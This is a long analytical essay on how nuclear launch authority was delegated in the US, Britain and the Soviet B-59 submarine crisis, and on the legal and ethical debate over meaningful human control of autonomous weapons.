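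The surviving texts contain other limits. A February 1957 draft, summarized in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* from The President and the Bomb, restricted any strike to "such size and numbers of weapons" as were necessary and required an immediate report to the president. The Joint Chiefs' instructions to Strategic Air Command, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, include a passage that applies only if a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved. In the State Department's matching *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs told the commander to warn bomber crews that a recall might reach them before they arrived at their targets. The permission also lapsed as soon as a commander could talk to the president or a successor again.

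These safeguards were all written instructions, and the commander had to judge whether events met their conditions. Silence from Washington might mean that a bomb had destroyed the city, or only that communications had failed. Eisenhower wanted to make sure nobody "assumed" the authority "through accident or misinformation." He accepted the remaining risk because he trusted his commanders and did not think Soviet leaders would make decisions that destroyed their own country.

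Secrecy made the arrangement less useful as a deterrent. Advance permission can discourage an attack on the capital only if the attacker suspects that someone outside the capital has it. But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allied governments would find out and try to restrict the weapons, or even expel American forces.

Eisenhower's successors kept the permission in place and kept it secret. Eisenhower's aide General Andrew Goodpaster briefed Kennedy on the emergency procedures, according to the entry for a January 1961 memorandum in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. Kennedy tacitly reaffirmed the instructions, and Johnson approved nearly the same ones in March 1964. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised the subject in that year's campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had this authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower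 accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

Blair reported that President Clinton withdrew most of this authority in about 1993, but did not specify what remained. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* (Los Angeles Times, 1998) cited unnamed sources who said some of it still existed. The White House would not comment.

### Locks for allies, then for crews

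In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) explains that the United States was placing more and more weapons on foreign soil and wanted to be sure that its allies could not use them on their own. The locks were not initially meant to stop thieves or rogue generals. They let Washington give up some physical control of the weapons while keeping the ability to fire them.

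Once weapons are locked, the always/never dilemma returns in deciding who keeps the code, and Elliott sees no technical way out of it. Kennedy ordered the locks but kept Eisenhower's advance permission in force. A commander with that permission could use a locked weapon only if he, or someone he could still reach, had the code.

The Minuteman missiles had a lock controlled from a panel in each underground launch center. The panel had eight thumbwheels, like those on a bicycle lock, and it had to send the missiles the number on its wheels before they would accept a launch command. Blair says that until 1977 the number was always 00000000. The crew checked that the wheels stood at zero and turned a switch by 45 degrees, and the missiles were ready for the launch keys. Elliott, who repeats the story, says Strategic Air Command chose zeros so that the lock would not slow down a launch.

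The Air Force denied this in a document it prepared for Congress, stating that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair responded in 2015 by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition states that "under normal conditions" the wheels will be set at 00000000. "Normal conditions" could mean peacetime, with the crew dialing in a real code for war, but the launch checklist of that period had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 edition gives a different normal setting and adds a step for the crew to "insert unlock code", which suggests that earlier crews did not need to enter one.

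Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 is even stronger evidence. It records that the command needed to "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the launch control center (LCC). New panels would then work only with a code that arrived in the launch order. By the command's own account, then, crews had previously had the code in the room with them. The Air Force disputes which digits the code contained, but even if it is right, the crews could still have launched without a code from outside.

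(There is some doubt about what to call the device. Elliott notes that an eight-digit code matches none of the usual categories of permissive action link, and that people sometimes call the locks on silo missiles "permissive enable links" instead.)

By Blair's account, the change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and it had little to do with fear of rogue officers. Fewer crews meant more frequent shifts, so the command decided to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. This weakened the rule that two qualified people must watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls, so the command needed a technical safeguard to compensate. The official history supports the main point, describing the new equipment as a way to prevent unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept." Blair adds that crews had been sleeping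 on duty all along, in violation of the rule.

The Navy's admirals later warned that locks lead people to undervalue human safeguards, and the Air Force had done so when it replaced a second waking officer with a code. The change was probably still worthwhile, because an officer who is awake can be persuaded or overpowered, and if Blair is right, the second officer was often asleep anyway. But like the Navy's later safe, the code moved some of the risk to the command posts.

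Early Minuteman crews also had to worry about accidental launches. The 1962 manual describes an alarm that meant about half the conditions for a launch had been met and "a single error or additional malfunction" could start the countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, all the command could do was park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open. He says crews did this several times during the Cold War.

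### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain has put its nuclear weapons on submarines and sends them to sea without a lock controlled from outside the submarine. The main public account is *United Kingdom* (2019) by Gower, a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence. He states that the system has no permissive action links, "either physical or electronic". From what is public, he concludes that each submarine carries everything it needs to launch against a wide range of possible enemies.

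The government used to be less forthcoming. Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, shows that Lord Kennet asked whether Britain's American-made Trident missiles would have coded locks, and whether Britain alone would control those locks. The minister, Lord Henley, refused to discuss the details and said only that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent." Gower used only public information, so his statement is good evidence but not official confirmation. His statement also fits the American safe of 1997, whose designers avoided altering any equipment shared with Britain. The directives that would show whether anything has changed since 2019 remain secret.

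In Britain, only the prime minister may order a launch. In a crisis the prime minister can name deputies, who take over the decision if the prime minister dies. Gower says the armed forces have no formal part in the decision beyond advising on whether an option can be carried out, and he considers Britain unique among nuclear powers in this.

A British launch order normally starts in a bunker deep under the Ministry of Defence in London. It gives the targets and the date and time of launch. The prime minister authenticates it, and two authorized people handle it together at every stage after that. On the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate the message and decode it with separate sets of cryptographic material. The submarine then moves to a launch position and waits for the launch time. A missile cannot be redirected or destroyed after launch, and a submarine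 may not receive a cancellation in time. Advisers would therefore urge a doubtful prime minister to hold the order back until the last safe moment.

All of this requires a surviving prime minister or deputy and a way to send the message. Britain is small, and a heavy enough attack might destroy both. So each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, with instructions for that case. The letter may order retaliation or forbid it, and only the sitting prime minister knows which. A captain who suspects that such an attack has happened must complete a long series of steps before opening the letter.

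There is no lock because the crew may need to act on the letter after an attack on London, which could destroy any code kept there. For deterrence, the letter's contents matter less than the crew's ability to act on them. An enemy can't read the letter and so can't rule out retaliation, even if the prime minister has forbidden it. That is presumably one reason Britain, unlike Eisenhower, could safely reveal its arrangement, as it did in a BBC radio program in 2008.

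American submarines before 1997 also sailed without an outside lock, but their captains never had permission to fire without an order. The letter in a British captain's safe may contain an order to fire. It is a kind of predelegation, to a much more junior officer than those Eisenhower authorized. The captain chooses whether to retaliate only if the letter leaves that open, but is responsible for deciding whether Britain has been destroyed. The captain must judge this mostly from a lack of signals, aboard a submarine that transmits only if it can no longer do its job.

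Several things make a mistake less likely. Messages travel by several routes at once, so losing one transmitter would not look like the destruction of the country. Opening the letter involves a process that takes considerable time. Since the Cold War, the submarines have normally been at several days' notice to fire, and their missiles have not been aimed at anything since 1994. But the procedure is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how reliably it would distinguish the country's destruction from a communications failure.

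Some captains have kept a veto that appears in no official account. Robert Forsyth, a former second in command of a submarine that carried Polaris, Britain's earlier missile system, disputed parts of Gower's article in a comment beneath it. He wrote that he and his captain had agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. Forsyth argues that captains must judge an order for themselves, because under the Nuremberg principles a superior's order does not remove their responsibility. He also complains that a captain on patrol cannot ask what the targets are or why London has chosen them.

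Gower was appalled and accused Forsyth of insubordination that had left a "gaping hole" in the country's security. He said that officers with such convictions should have resigned. He has a point about elected governments, since a prime minister would not have known that the officers' obedience was conditional. But the hole was narrower than he suggests, because the two officers would have refused only to strike first. They were prepared to retaliate, which is what the Polaris force existed to threaten.

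Gower and Forsyth also disagree about the history. Gower writes that the last-resort procedure has existed since Britain first had missile submarines, while Forsyth remembers no letters in his time and says they came later. Both could be right if the early procedure did not use letters.

### The torpedo on B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy, which was blockading Cuba by the time they arrived, did not know about the torpedoes. Its ships dropped small practice charges to signal the submarines to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signals, but the captains later said it never reached them.

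Nobody has produced a written order covering the nuclear torpedoes. Stricker's *Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4, one of the other submarines, recalling a briefing by Vice Admiral Rassokha. In Ketov's account, the captains could use the torpedo if an attack holed the hull underwater, if gunfire holed it on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. Rassokha then advised them to use the nuclear weapons first and work out afterward what to do next. The National Security Archive (2012) also describes oral instructions to fire if the Americans attacked and broke the hull.

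Other evidence points to tighter control. On a third submarine, B-130, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one. The officer responsible for that weapon objected that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) takes the story from a book by an American officer who took part in the blockade. The captain later told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire, "because we would go up with it if we did", and had given the order to impress the political officer. Both accounts may be accurate, and the captains and the officers guarding the torpedoes may have sailed with contradictory orders.

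On 27 October American destroyers surrounded the submarine B-59, commanded by Valentin Savitsky. Its batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside was at least 45 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. Savitsky could not reach Moscow. The destroyers dropped charges that were supposed to be harmless, but a lieutenant from the *Beale* later said that he and his shipmates had also dropped hand grenades. They packed the grenades in toilet roll tubes, which held the pins down until the cardboard fell apart near the submarine, according to a press report republished by the National Security Archive.

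Accounts of what happened next differ. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, gives his in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. He says that after about four hours of explosions, Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was still underwater and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started and that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. Then he calmed down, consulted Vasili Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard as a passenger and held the same rank as Savitsky.

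In a 2012 interview, Ketov placed the crisis after the submarine had surfaced (National Security Archive, 2022). By his account, Savitsky climbed onto the conning tower that night, and American aircraft dazzled him with searchlights and fired their guns close by. He thought the war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and not attacking, and called him back. Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

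*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* contains Arkhipov's own account of the scene on the tower, which he gave at a Moscow conference in 1997. He confirmed the searchlights and the gunfire. He said that the captain, Savitsky, "could have instinctively" ordered a dive, and that once they were underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at them or past them. But he said Savitsky was too dazed to give any order. He quoted battle instructions that allowed the captain to use conventional weapons if the submarine came under attack. He did not mention the nuclear torpedo or anything he had done to calm Savitsky.

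None of these witnesses is ideal. Arkhipov was the only one on the tower, but he was angry that a newspaper had published the story and considered it a smear on the Soviet armed forces. Orlov was on board but not on the tower, and Ketov was on another submarine. Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that when Orlov's story came out, the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov was one of those captains, so he seems to have changed his mind by 2012. Two more officers from B-59, one of them in charge of a torpedo unit, later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo. The report the captains drafted for Moscow in December 1962 mentions no such incident, though they had good reason to leave it out.

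Later retellings have added confusion. In a version at George Mason University, Savitsky gives the order at 5 p.m. By Stricker's times, that was only eleven minutes after the *Beale* started signaling, and the submarine surfaced at 8:59 p.m. Orlov's four hours would put the order shortly before the submarine surfaced. Stricker himself gives the date as 29 October, which the American deck logs contradict, and attributes the captain's outburst to a political officer called Valentin Grigorievich, which is Savitsky's own first name and patronymic.

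The most famous version, in which Arkhipov cast the only vote against firing, has the weakest support. Arms Control Wonk (2010) says that three officers had privately promised one another to fire only if they all agreed, and that the vote went two to one. The same post warns about relying on oral histories. Neither Orlov nor Ketov describes a vote. Svetlana Savranskaya, who runs the National Security Archive's Russian programs, says that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order. If those two were Arkhipov and Maslennikov, either could have vetoed it. In the accounts of that night, though, Arkhipov persuaded his captain and did not overrule him.

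Savitsky could not have fired the torpedo alone. Stricker reports that it was not fully ready for combat, and that one designated officer, who slept beside it, held the only keys for loading it. That officer would have had to prepare it with help from other sailors. This was a physical barrier of a kind, but it depended on men who were under the captain's command and as hot and frightened as he was.

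Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo, since several men from his submarine say so. How close the crew came to firing it is much less certain. Orlov himself thought an accident was the greater danger.

Arkhipov's presence was also partly luck. The brigade's two senior officers sailed with the four submarines, and Dubivko's *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* places the brigade commander on B-4 and Arkhipov on B-59. Dubivko commanded B-36, which carried neither officer. After the Americans forced him to surface, he reported it to headquarters 48 times before anyone answered. When the captains got home, he heard that Marshal Grechko had said he himself would sooner have sunk than surfaced.

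Moscow had firmer control over some of the Soviet weapons on Cuba itself. The National Security Archive (2013) found that the long-range missiles there probably could not be fired without codes from Moscow. The 98 smaller nuclear weapons on the island had no such protection. A draft order of September 1962 would have let local commanders use them against an American attack if they lost contact with Moscow. The defense minister never signed it, but one of the operation's planners said that commanders had received the same permission orally. On 27 October, the day of the B-59 incident, Moscow cabled the commander on Cuba to forbid the use of these weapons without its order. Moscow could not reach Savitsky, so any permission he had been given before sailing still stood.

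In 1962 a Soviet submarine captain had only oral instructions to guide him. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system for sending a launch order even if its leaders were dead.

| Force | Who may order a launch | Who can physically fire | If the leadership is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| American forces under Eisenhower's instructions, from 1959 | The president, or a few senior commanders under stated conditions | The crews who have the weapons | The head of Strategic Air Command may order an attack on the Soviet Union after a confirmed attack on the United States |
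| Minuteman missiles before 1977 | The president or a successor, or a commander with advance permission | The launch crews, without a code from outside | A surviving commander with advance permission can order a launch; without an order, crews are able to fire but not allowed to |
| Minuteman missiles since 1977 | The president or a successor; most advance permission ended in about 1993 | The launch crews, once a code arrives | A successor orders the launch through a surviving command post; if no code arrives, the crews cannot fire |
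| British submarines, as described in 2019 | The prime minister or a named deputy | The submarine's crew, without a code from outside | The captain opens the prime minister's letter and follows it |
| B-59 in October 1962 | Moscow; perhaps also the captain, if an attack holed the hull and two other officers agreed | The captain, the officer with the torpedo's keys and the torpedo crew | No separate instruction is known; any oral permission would still have applied |

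## The view that law and morality require human control over each use of force

According to Ketov, Savitsky mistook the American signals for an attack on the tower of B-59, but Arkhipov did not. Some humanitarian groups and governments hold that lawful fighting depends on judgments like Arkhipov's, that people must make them, and that a weapon that picks its own targets puts those judgments at risk. Savitsky's mistake was also a human judgment, so the view needs more support than confidence in people.

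The best-known proponent of this view is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral organization that protects and assists victims of war under the Geneva Conventions. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign it co-founded, argue for a stricter version. At least 129 countries support negotiating a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025).

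On this view, somebody must have been in a position to judge and limit each strike, but need not have ordered it individually. Neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch asks that a person approve every shot, though people often think the view demands this. The ICRC (2026) writes, "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons." It wants to ban those whose behavior their users cannot understand, predict and explain, and also those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons, such as a ship's missile defenses, would stay legal within limits on what they attack, where, and for how long. In May 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025) told diplomats in online consultations that "absolute human control is not required."

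### Judgments that the law gives to people

The fullest version of the legal argument is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who attacks must judge the situation: whether this soldier is surrendering, whether this truck still carries troops, whether the likely civilian harm is excessive next to the military gain.
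2. The law places these judgments on the people who plan, order or carry out the attack, and they cannot hand them over to a machine.
3. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.
4. That person must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and the whole time in which it is active.
5. Nobody can do that unless the weapon is predictable and works within tight limits. If the targets are people, hardly any limits are tight enough.

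The fourth step depends on what counts as an "attack". Lawyers dispute whether someone whose weapon strikes ten times in an afternoon has made one attack or ten, and when the attack began. The ICRC holds that each strike on a chosen target is a separate attack, and that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. So each strike must be lawful by itself, and the user has to determine that before activating the weapon.

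Whether anyone can judge in advance that a target will be lawful depends largely on the target. A tank is a military object by nature and will still be one in an hour. A hotel is a lawful target only while troops are staying in it, and a bridge perhaps only when enemy forces are about to cross. The ICRC compares a weapon that searches for the sonar signature and shape of a type of enemy submarine with one that searches for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. The first is unlikely to hit a merchant ship by mistake, but the second may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

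Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to aim it. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. The United States and Canada treat it as a wish to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing. Swarms of such weapons that could not recognize the wounded or the surrendering might leave no survivors, and the law has long forbidden fighting on that basis.

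But gunners also kill people they never see. An artillery crew may fire at a tree line on a report that is several minutes old, and the shell will hit whoever is there, soldier or civilian. If the law accepts the crew's judgment, made beforehand and from a distance, it is hard to see why it should reject that of an officer who releases a weapon that uses a sensor to detect its target before striking. The ICRC answers that the gunners choose the place and the moment, while the user of an autonomous weapon chooses neither precisely. It concedes that this can be a matter of degree. A sensor might well do better than a shell at sparing civilians, but the gunners know much more about when and where they will strike. A weapon that searches a small patch of sea for one minute is closer to the shell than to a weapon that searches a province for a day. The artillery comparison is therefore an argument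 against a ban on all target selection by machines, which the ICRC does not want, but a much weaker argument against limits.

Mines are a worse example for the critics. The ICRC regards a mine that its victim sets off as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. Governments tried to restrict landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, when they required measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays live. Most governments decided that these restrictions were not enough for mines designed to be set off by a person, and banned those in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC wants the rules for newer weapons to make the same distinction between people and objects.

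The claim about human targets is the part of the legal argument most open to challenge, because it rests partly on what software can recognize today. The ICRC writes that only humans can reliably assess the context of a gesture of surrender, and Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that a machine will ever read people as accurately as a person does. But predictions about what software will never do have often been wrong, and frightened soldiers misread surrenders too. If realistic tests showed a weapon recognizing surrender more reliably than infantry do, a commander could judge its strikes in advance with more confidence, and the legal objection would be weaker. The ICRC doesn't claim that current law forbids every such weapon. It wants a new treaty partly because governments disagree about what the existing rules require.

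Some weapons act too fast for anyone to intervene. The ICRC argues that this does not excuse their users from the duty to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a slower weapon would do the job and leave time to call off the strike, the commander may have to use it. A ship's crew with a cruise missile seconds away has no slower option, so this reasoning should not rule out the ship's automatic mode. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) extends the point to software that proposes targets. A force that chooses to speed up its own targeting cannot use lack of time as an excuse for not checking.

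### Who answers for a death that nobody chose

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots* shaped most later debate about blame. He starts from the premise that people can fight a just war only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. He then imagines an artificially intelligent weapon that can act for its own reasons and kills enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not have foreseen that choice, and they may have warned the buyer that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commander sent the weapon out but did not pick the victims. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such a weapon, because nobody can fairly take the blame for the deaths it causes.

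The humanitarian organizations describe the problem differently, but their claims are compatible. The ICRC insists that humans "remain legally responsible" for the use of force, meaning that the duty to obey the law stays with people whatever weapon they use. Human Rights Watch warns that autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap," in which a court might be unable to convict anyone when people fail in that duty, because an operator who could not understand the machine may have lacked the intent or knowledge that most serious crimes require.

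The usual reply, which covers many cases, is that commanders answer for the weapons they choose to launch. A commander who releases a weapon with no idea what it will do is reckless, and we can blame them for that whatever the weapon does next. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would make the offense explicit. A commander might also release a well-tested weapon within sensible limits and still kill a family. Perhaps nobody is guilty in that case, but armies already have accidents of this kind when shells fall short.

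Sparrow had considered this reply. He thought it unfair to punish commanders for choices they did not control, and more unfair the more independent the machine was. Navies are more willing to do so, and a captain may lose command because the ship ran aground while the captain was asleep. But a conviction for war crimes is much more serious than losing a command, and it would be unfair to convict someone only for having been in charge.

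The cases that remain involve commanders who relied on other people's assurances. The testers say the company's data misled them, the company says the army used the weapon in conditions it was never built for, and the commander says nobody mentioned those conditions. All of them may have a reasonable excuse. Human Rights Watch notes that military licensing and contracting for AI, and the role of private companies, already make it harder to establish who is accountable. In a joint appeal in August 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC President Spoljaric warned of a world in which responsibility for errors "becomes harder to establish," which is a weaker claim than Sparrow's and much easier to defend.

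The argument about responsibility also describes a problem that governments could reduce. They could name in advance the people who answer for testing the weapon, setting its limits and launching it. They could compensate families without convicting anyone, although Human Rights Watch says victims are due prosecution as well as reparations. The difficulty of holding someone responsible seems to be a good reason to ban weapons that nobody can predict, but a much weaker reason to ban predictable ones.

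### Death by target profile

The dignity argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, brought it to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He wrote that people whom machines select for killing "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons" (quoted in Human Rights Watch 2024). The philosopher Peter Asaro had made a similar argument in 2012, drawing on due process. A court owes the accused a hearing before people who can weigh the case, and even a correct automatic verdict would not provide one. Asaro thinks a decision to kill requires human deliberation in the same way.

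Proponents of this view argue that nobody may decide to kill a person without being able to grasp what that person stands to lose, and that a machine cannot grasp this because it has no life of its own to lose. They conclude that a machine's selection of a target wrongs the victim, even if the victim is a combatant whom a soldier could lawfully have shot. Human Rights Watch calls the process "digital dehumanization" because the weapon acts on proxies for a person, such as weight, heat or sound. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* argues that killing by a machine process undermines both the victim's dignity and the human agency of the person who uses force.

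A civilian killed by mistake is no better off because a person made the mistake. If machines made fewer such mistakes, keeping people in charge for the sake of dignity would lead to more deaths, and most of us would probably accept a less dignified process if it gave us a better chance of surviving. Human Rights Watch responds to a related point, that soldiers and police also commit abuses. It argues that people can and do respect the rights of others every day and can understand the consequences when they fail, while a machine can do neither. That is true, but it doesn't show that people would kill fewer civilians. Someone who holds the dignity view has to argue that how people are killed matters as well as how many, and say how much it matters.

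Artillery is a problem for this argument too, because a gunner who shells a tree line gives no thought to the individuals under it. Anyone who condemns the machine but not the gunner has to say that the wrong lies in selecting a person by a profile, since a shell selects nobody. But soldiers also select by profile when they identify members of a declared hostile force by their uniforms and attack them. A soldier could still hesitate or show mercy, unlike a machine built to attack everyone who fits the profile. The value of that possibility probably depends on how often soldiers act on it, and they rarely can from an aircraft or a gun line.

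Tank crews are a harder case. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack tanks and warships, which have people inside. Its legal reason for treating these targets differently from soldiers on foot is sound, because a tank's status is much more stable than a person's. The dignity argument supports this distinction less well. As with soldiers on foot, a machine selects the target and nobody weighs the lives of the crew individually, although one can argue that the weapon's profile describes a vehicle and so doesn't reduce a person to data.

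The argument is strongest in policing. Heyns objected that a machine cannot consider "whether there is no other way out." Soldiers in war generally do not have to look for another way out before they attack an enemy fighter, but under the standards Human Rights Watch sets out, police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. An officer can, for example, try to talk a frightened person into putting down a knife. This is one reason Human Rights Watch wants any treaty to cover law enforcement as well as war.

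### What meaningful human control asks for

Campaigners call their standard "meaningful human control," a phrase that the British organization Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Human Rights Watch reports that Article 36's definition requires control over when, where and how people use a weapon, what or whom they use it against, and the effects. Human Rights Watch divides the standard into three components. The operator must understand how the weapon works. The weapon must be predictable and reliable, and must let the operator intervene. The operation must have limits on its area, duration and types of target.

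The ICRC starts from the weapon's effects. In its 2024 ICRC submission it says that the law requires human control over those effects in each specific attack, but not necessarily over the weapon itself at every stage. It added that a treaty could do without the words "human control" if the detailed rules secured it. (It does use the fuller phrase "meaningful human control" in the headline of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from November.)

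The detailed rules are easier to follow with an example. Take the brigade that Tan describes, whose drones arrive to find that the enemy tanks have scattered. Under the ICRC's proposals, the drones could hunt for them on these conditions:

- **Targets.** They may attack tanks, which are military by nature, but not trucks the enemy has borrowed, and not soldiers on foot.
- **Area and time.** They search only the ground, and only for the period, that the commander assessed before launch.
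- **Number.** The commander caps how many strikes they can make.
- **Setting.** No civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Intervention.** As far as feasible, a person supervises the drones and can switch them off in time. If that isn't feasible, they must be able to destroy or disable themselves.

The drones must also be predictable, and the ICRC doubts that this is possible for some swarms or for weapons that keep learning after launch. But the conditions don't require a person to approve any individual shot. If supervision were not feasible at all, a weapon with a human out of the loop could apparently still meet them, provided it could disable itself.

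The condition about setting is the strictest, because the ICRC would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether, while the existing proportionality rule allows some civilian harm if the military gain is large enough. Almost any town in the search area would rule out the drones, and a single farmhouse might too.

According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons now in service come close to these limits, and a person can nearly always intervene. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. There are unconfirmed cases. Government-aligned forces in Libya reportedly used the Kargu-2, a drone that Human Rights Watch lists among autonomous weapons. The ICRC sees the lack of established practice as an opportunity, because bans have worked best on weapons that no army yet relied on, such as certain exploding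 bullets, which governments renounced in 1868, and blinding lasers.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, "tracking", requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the morally relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, if those people would want to stop because a school bus has driven into view, the system must stop. The second, "tracing", requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and why others would hold that person responsible for its effects.

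A person's approval doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. The hurried commander in The Cove's example is in the loop but may fail the tracing condition, because the commander hardly knows how the model arrived at the target. A ship's gun in automatic mode, far from any air route, might meet both conditions without anyone approving the shot. The tracing condition also addresses Sparrow's worry, because it requires in advance that there be someone who could fairly be blamed.

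Tracking is harder to turn into a rule, because an inspector can measure a time limit or a search area but would struggle to certify that a weapon responds to the right moral reasons. The condition is also more permissive than campaigners would like. A very capable machine might track its users' reasons better than a tired human operator, and on this account that would be a reason to give it more freedom.

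### Where the holders disagree

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC disagree mainly about when people must exercise control. Human Rights Watch wants them to do so "at the time of attack, not long before." The ICRC can accept those words, but only because it considers the attack to begin when the weapon is activated. The difference is trivial for a gun that fires within seconds of being switched on. For drones that search for an hour, the ICRC would ask whether the commander's original assessment still covers every possible strike, while Human Rights Watch would probably say that somebody has to weigh the civilian harm again.

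They also differ in how far they trust limits on where weapons may be used. Governments used to defend cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, by saying they could safely use them against tanks in a desert. A Human Rights Watch researcher told the online consultations that states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns, including in every conflict zone where the researcher had documented their use. A rule that allows a weapon only in empty places may not last once armies own the weapon. The ICRC also worries about misuse, and cites it in support of a complete ban on weapons that target people, but it still relies on limits for the rest.

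Stop Killer Robots goes furthest, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Human Rights Watch joined the call in June 2026. The moratorium would cover decision-support systems, even those where a person must approve each proposal, and would have ruled out at least part of the American targeting in Iran. The campaign wants it to last until, among other things, people can use such systems at a speed and scale within their "cognitive capacities." The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, although the ICRC says elsewhere that AI should support human decisions and not replace them.

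Governments that back new rules tend to use looser language. In 2022, 70 states stressed the need for people to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" over weapons, in a statement that the ICRC quotes. "Appropriate" is also the key word in the American standard, and a government could endorse the statement without accepting either of the ICRC's bans. Some governments care as much about who writes the rules. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, argued at a UN meeting in May 2025 that every member state should take part, "regardless of size or technological capability".

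The July 2026 draft from the Geneva talks omits the ban on weapons that target people and drops an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed wording to add both in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and wrote that their absence would "significantly undermine" the draft. It still urged governments to adopt the draft and start negotiating from it.

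## Why armed forces have themselves wanted a person to decide

Officers have had their own reasons for keeping the decision to fire with a person, and most of these would hold even without a campaign for a treaty. Commanders want to know what a weapon will do after they launch it, and they dread killing their own troops. Political leaders want to be able to limit or stop a fight. Armies rely on giving orders to people who will answer for what they do, and a soldier on the spot sometimes notices what a sensor misses.

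Armed forces have wanted a person to decide mostly for practical reasons, rather than from a moral objection to machines that choose targets, judging by three American weapons that the services held back or withdrew. These were an anti-ship missile, a munition that hunted missile launchers, and a ground robot with a machine gun.

### A missile that officers avoided firing

In 1982 the US Navy put into service a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile for sinking ships beyond the horizon. Robert Work, deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, describes how it worked in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The crew fired the missile along a bearing toward an enemy ship, with an estimate of the range. If the missile found nothing when it got there, it flew a search pattern with its radar on, covering everywhere the ship could have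 gone since the launch. It attacked whatever it found without further human approval.

If the missile took half an hour to arrive, a ship doing 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of where it started, a search area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area would be about 2,800. CIMSEC's *Fighting DMO, Pt. 2*, an analysis of naval firepower, notes that missiles can often fly farther than anyone can effectively target them.

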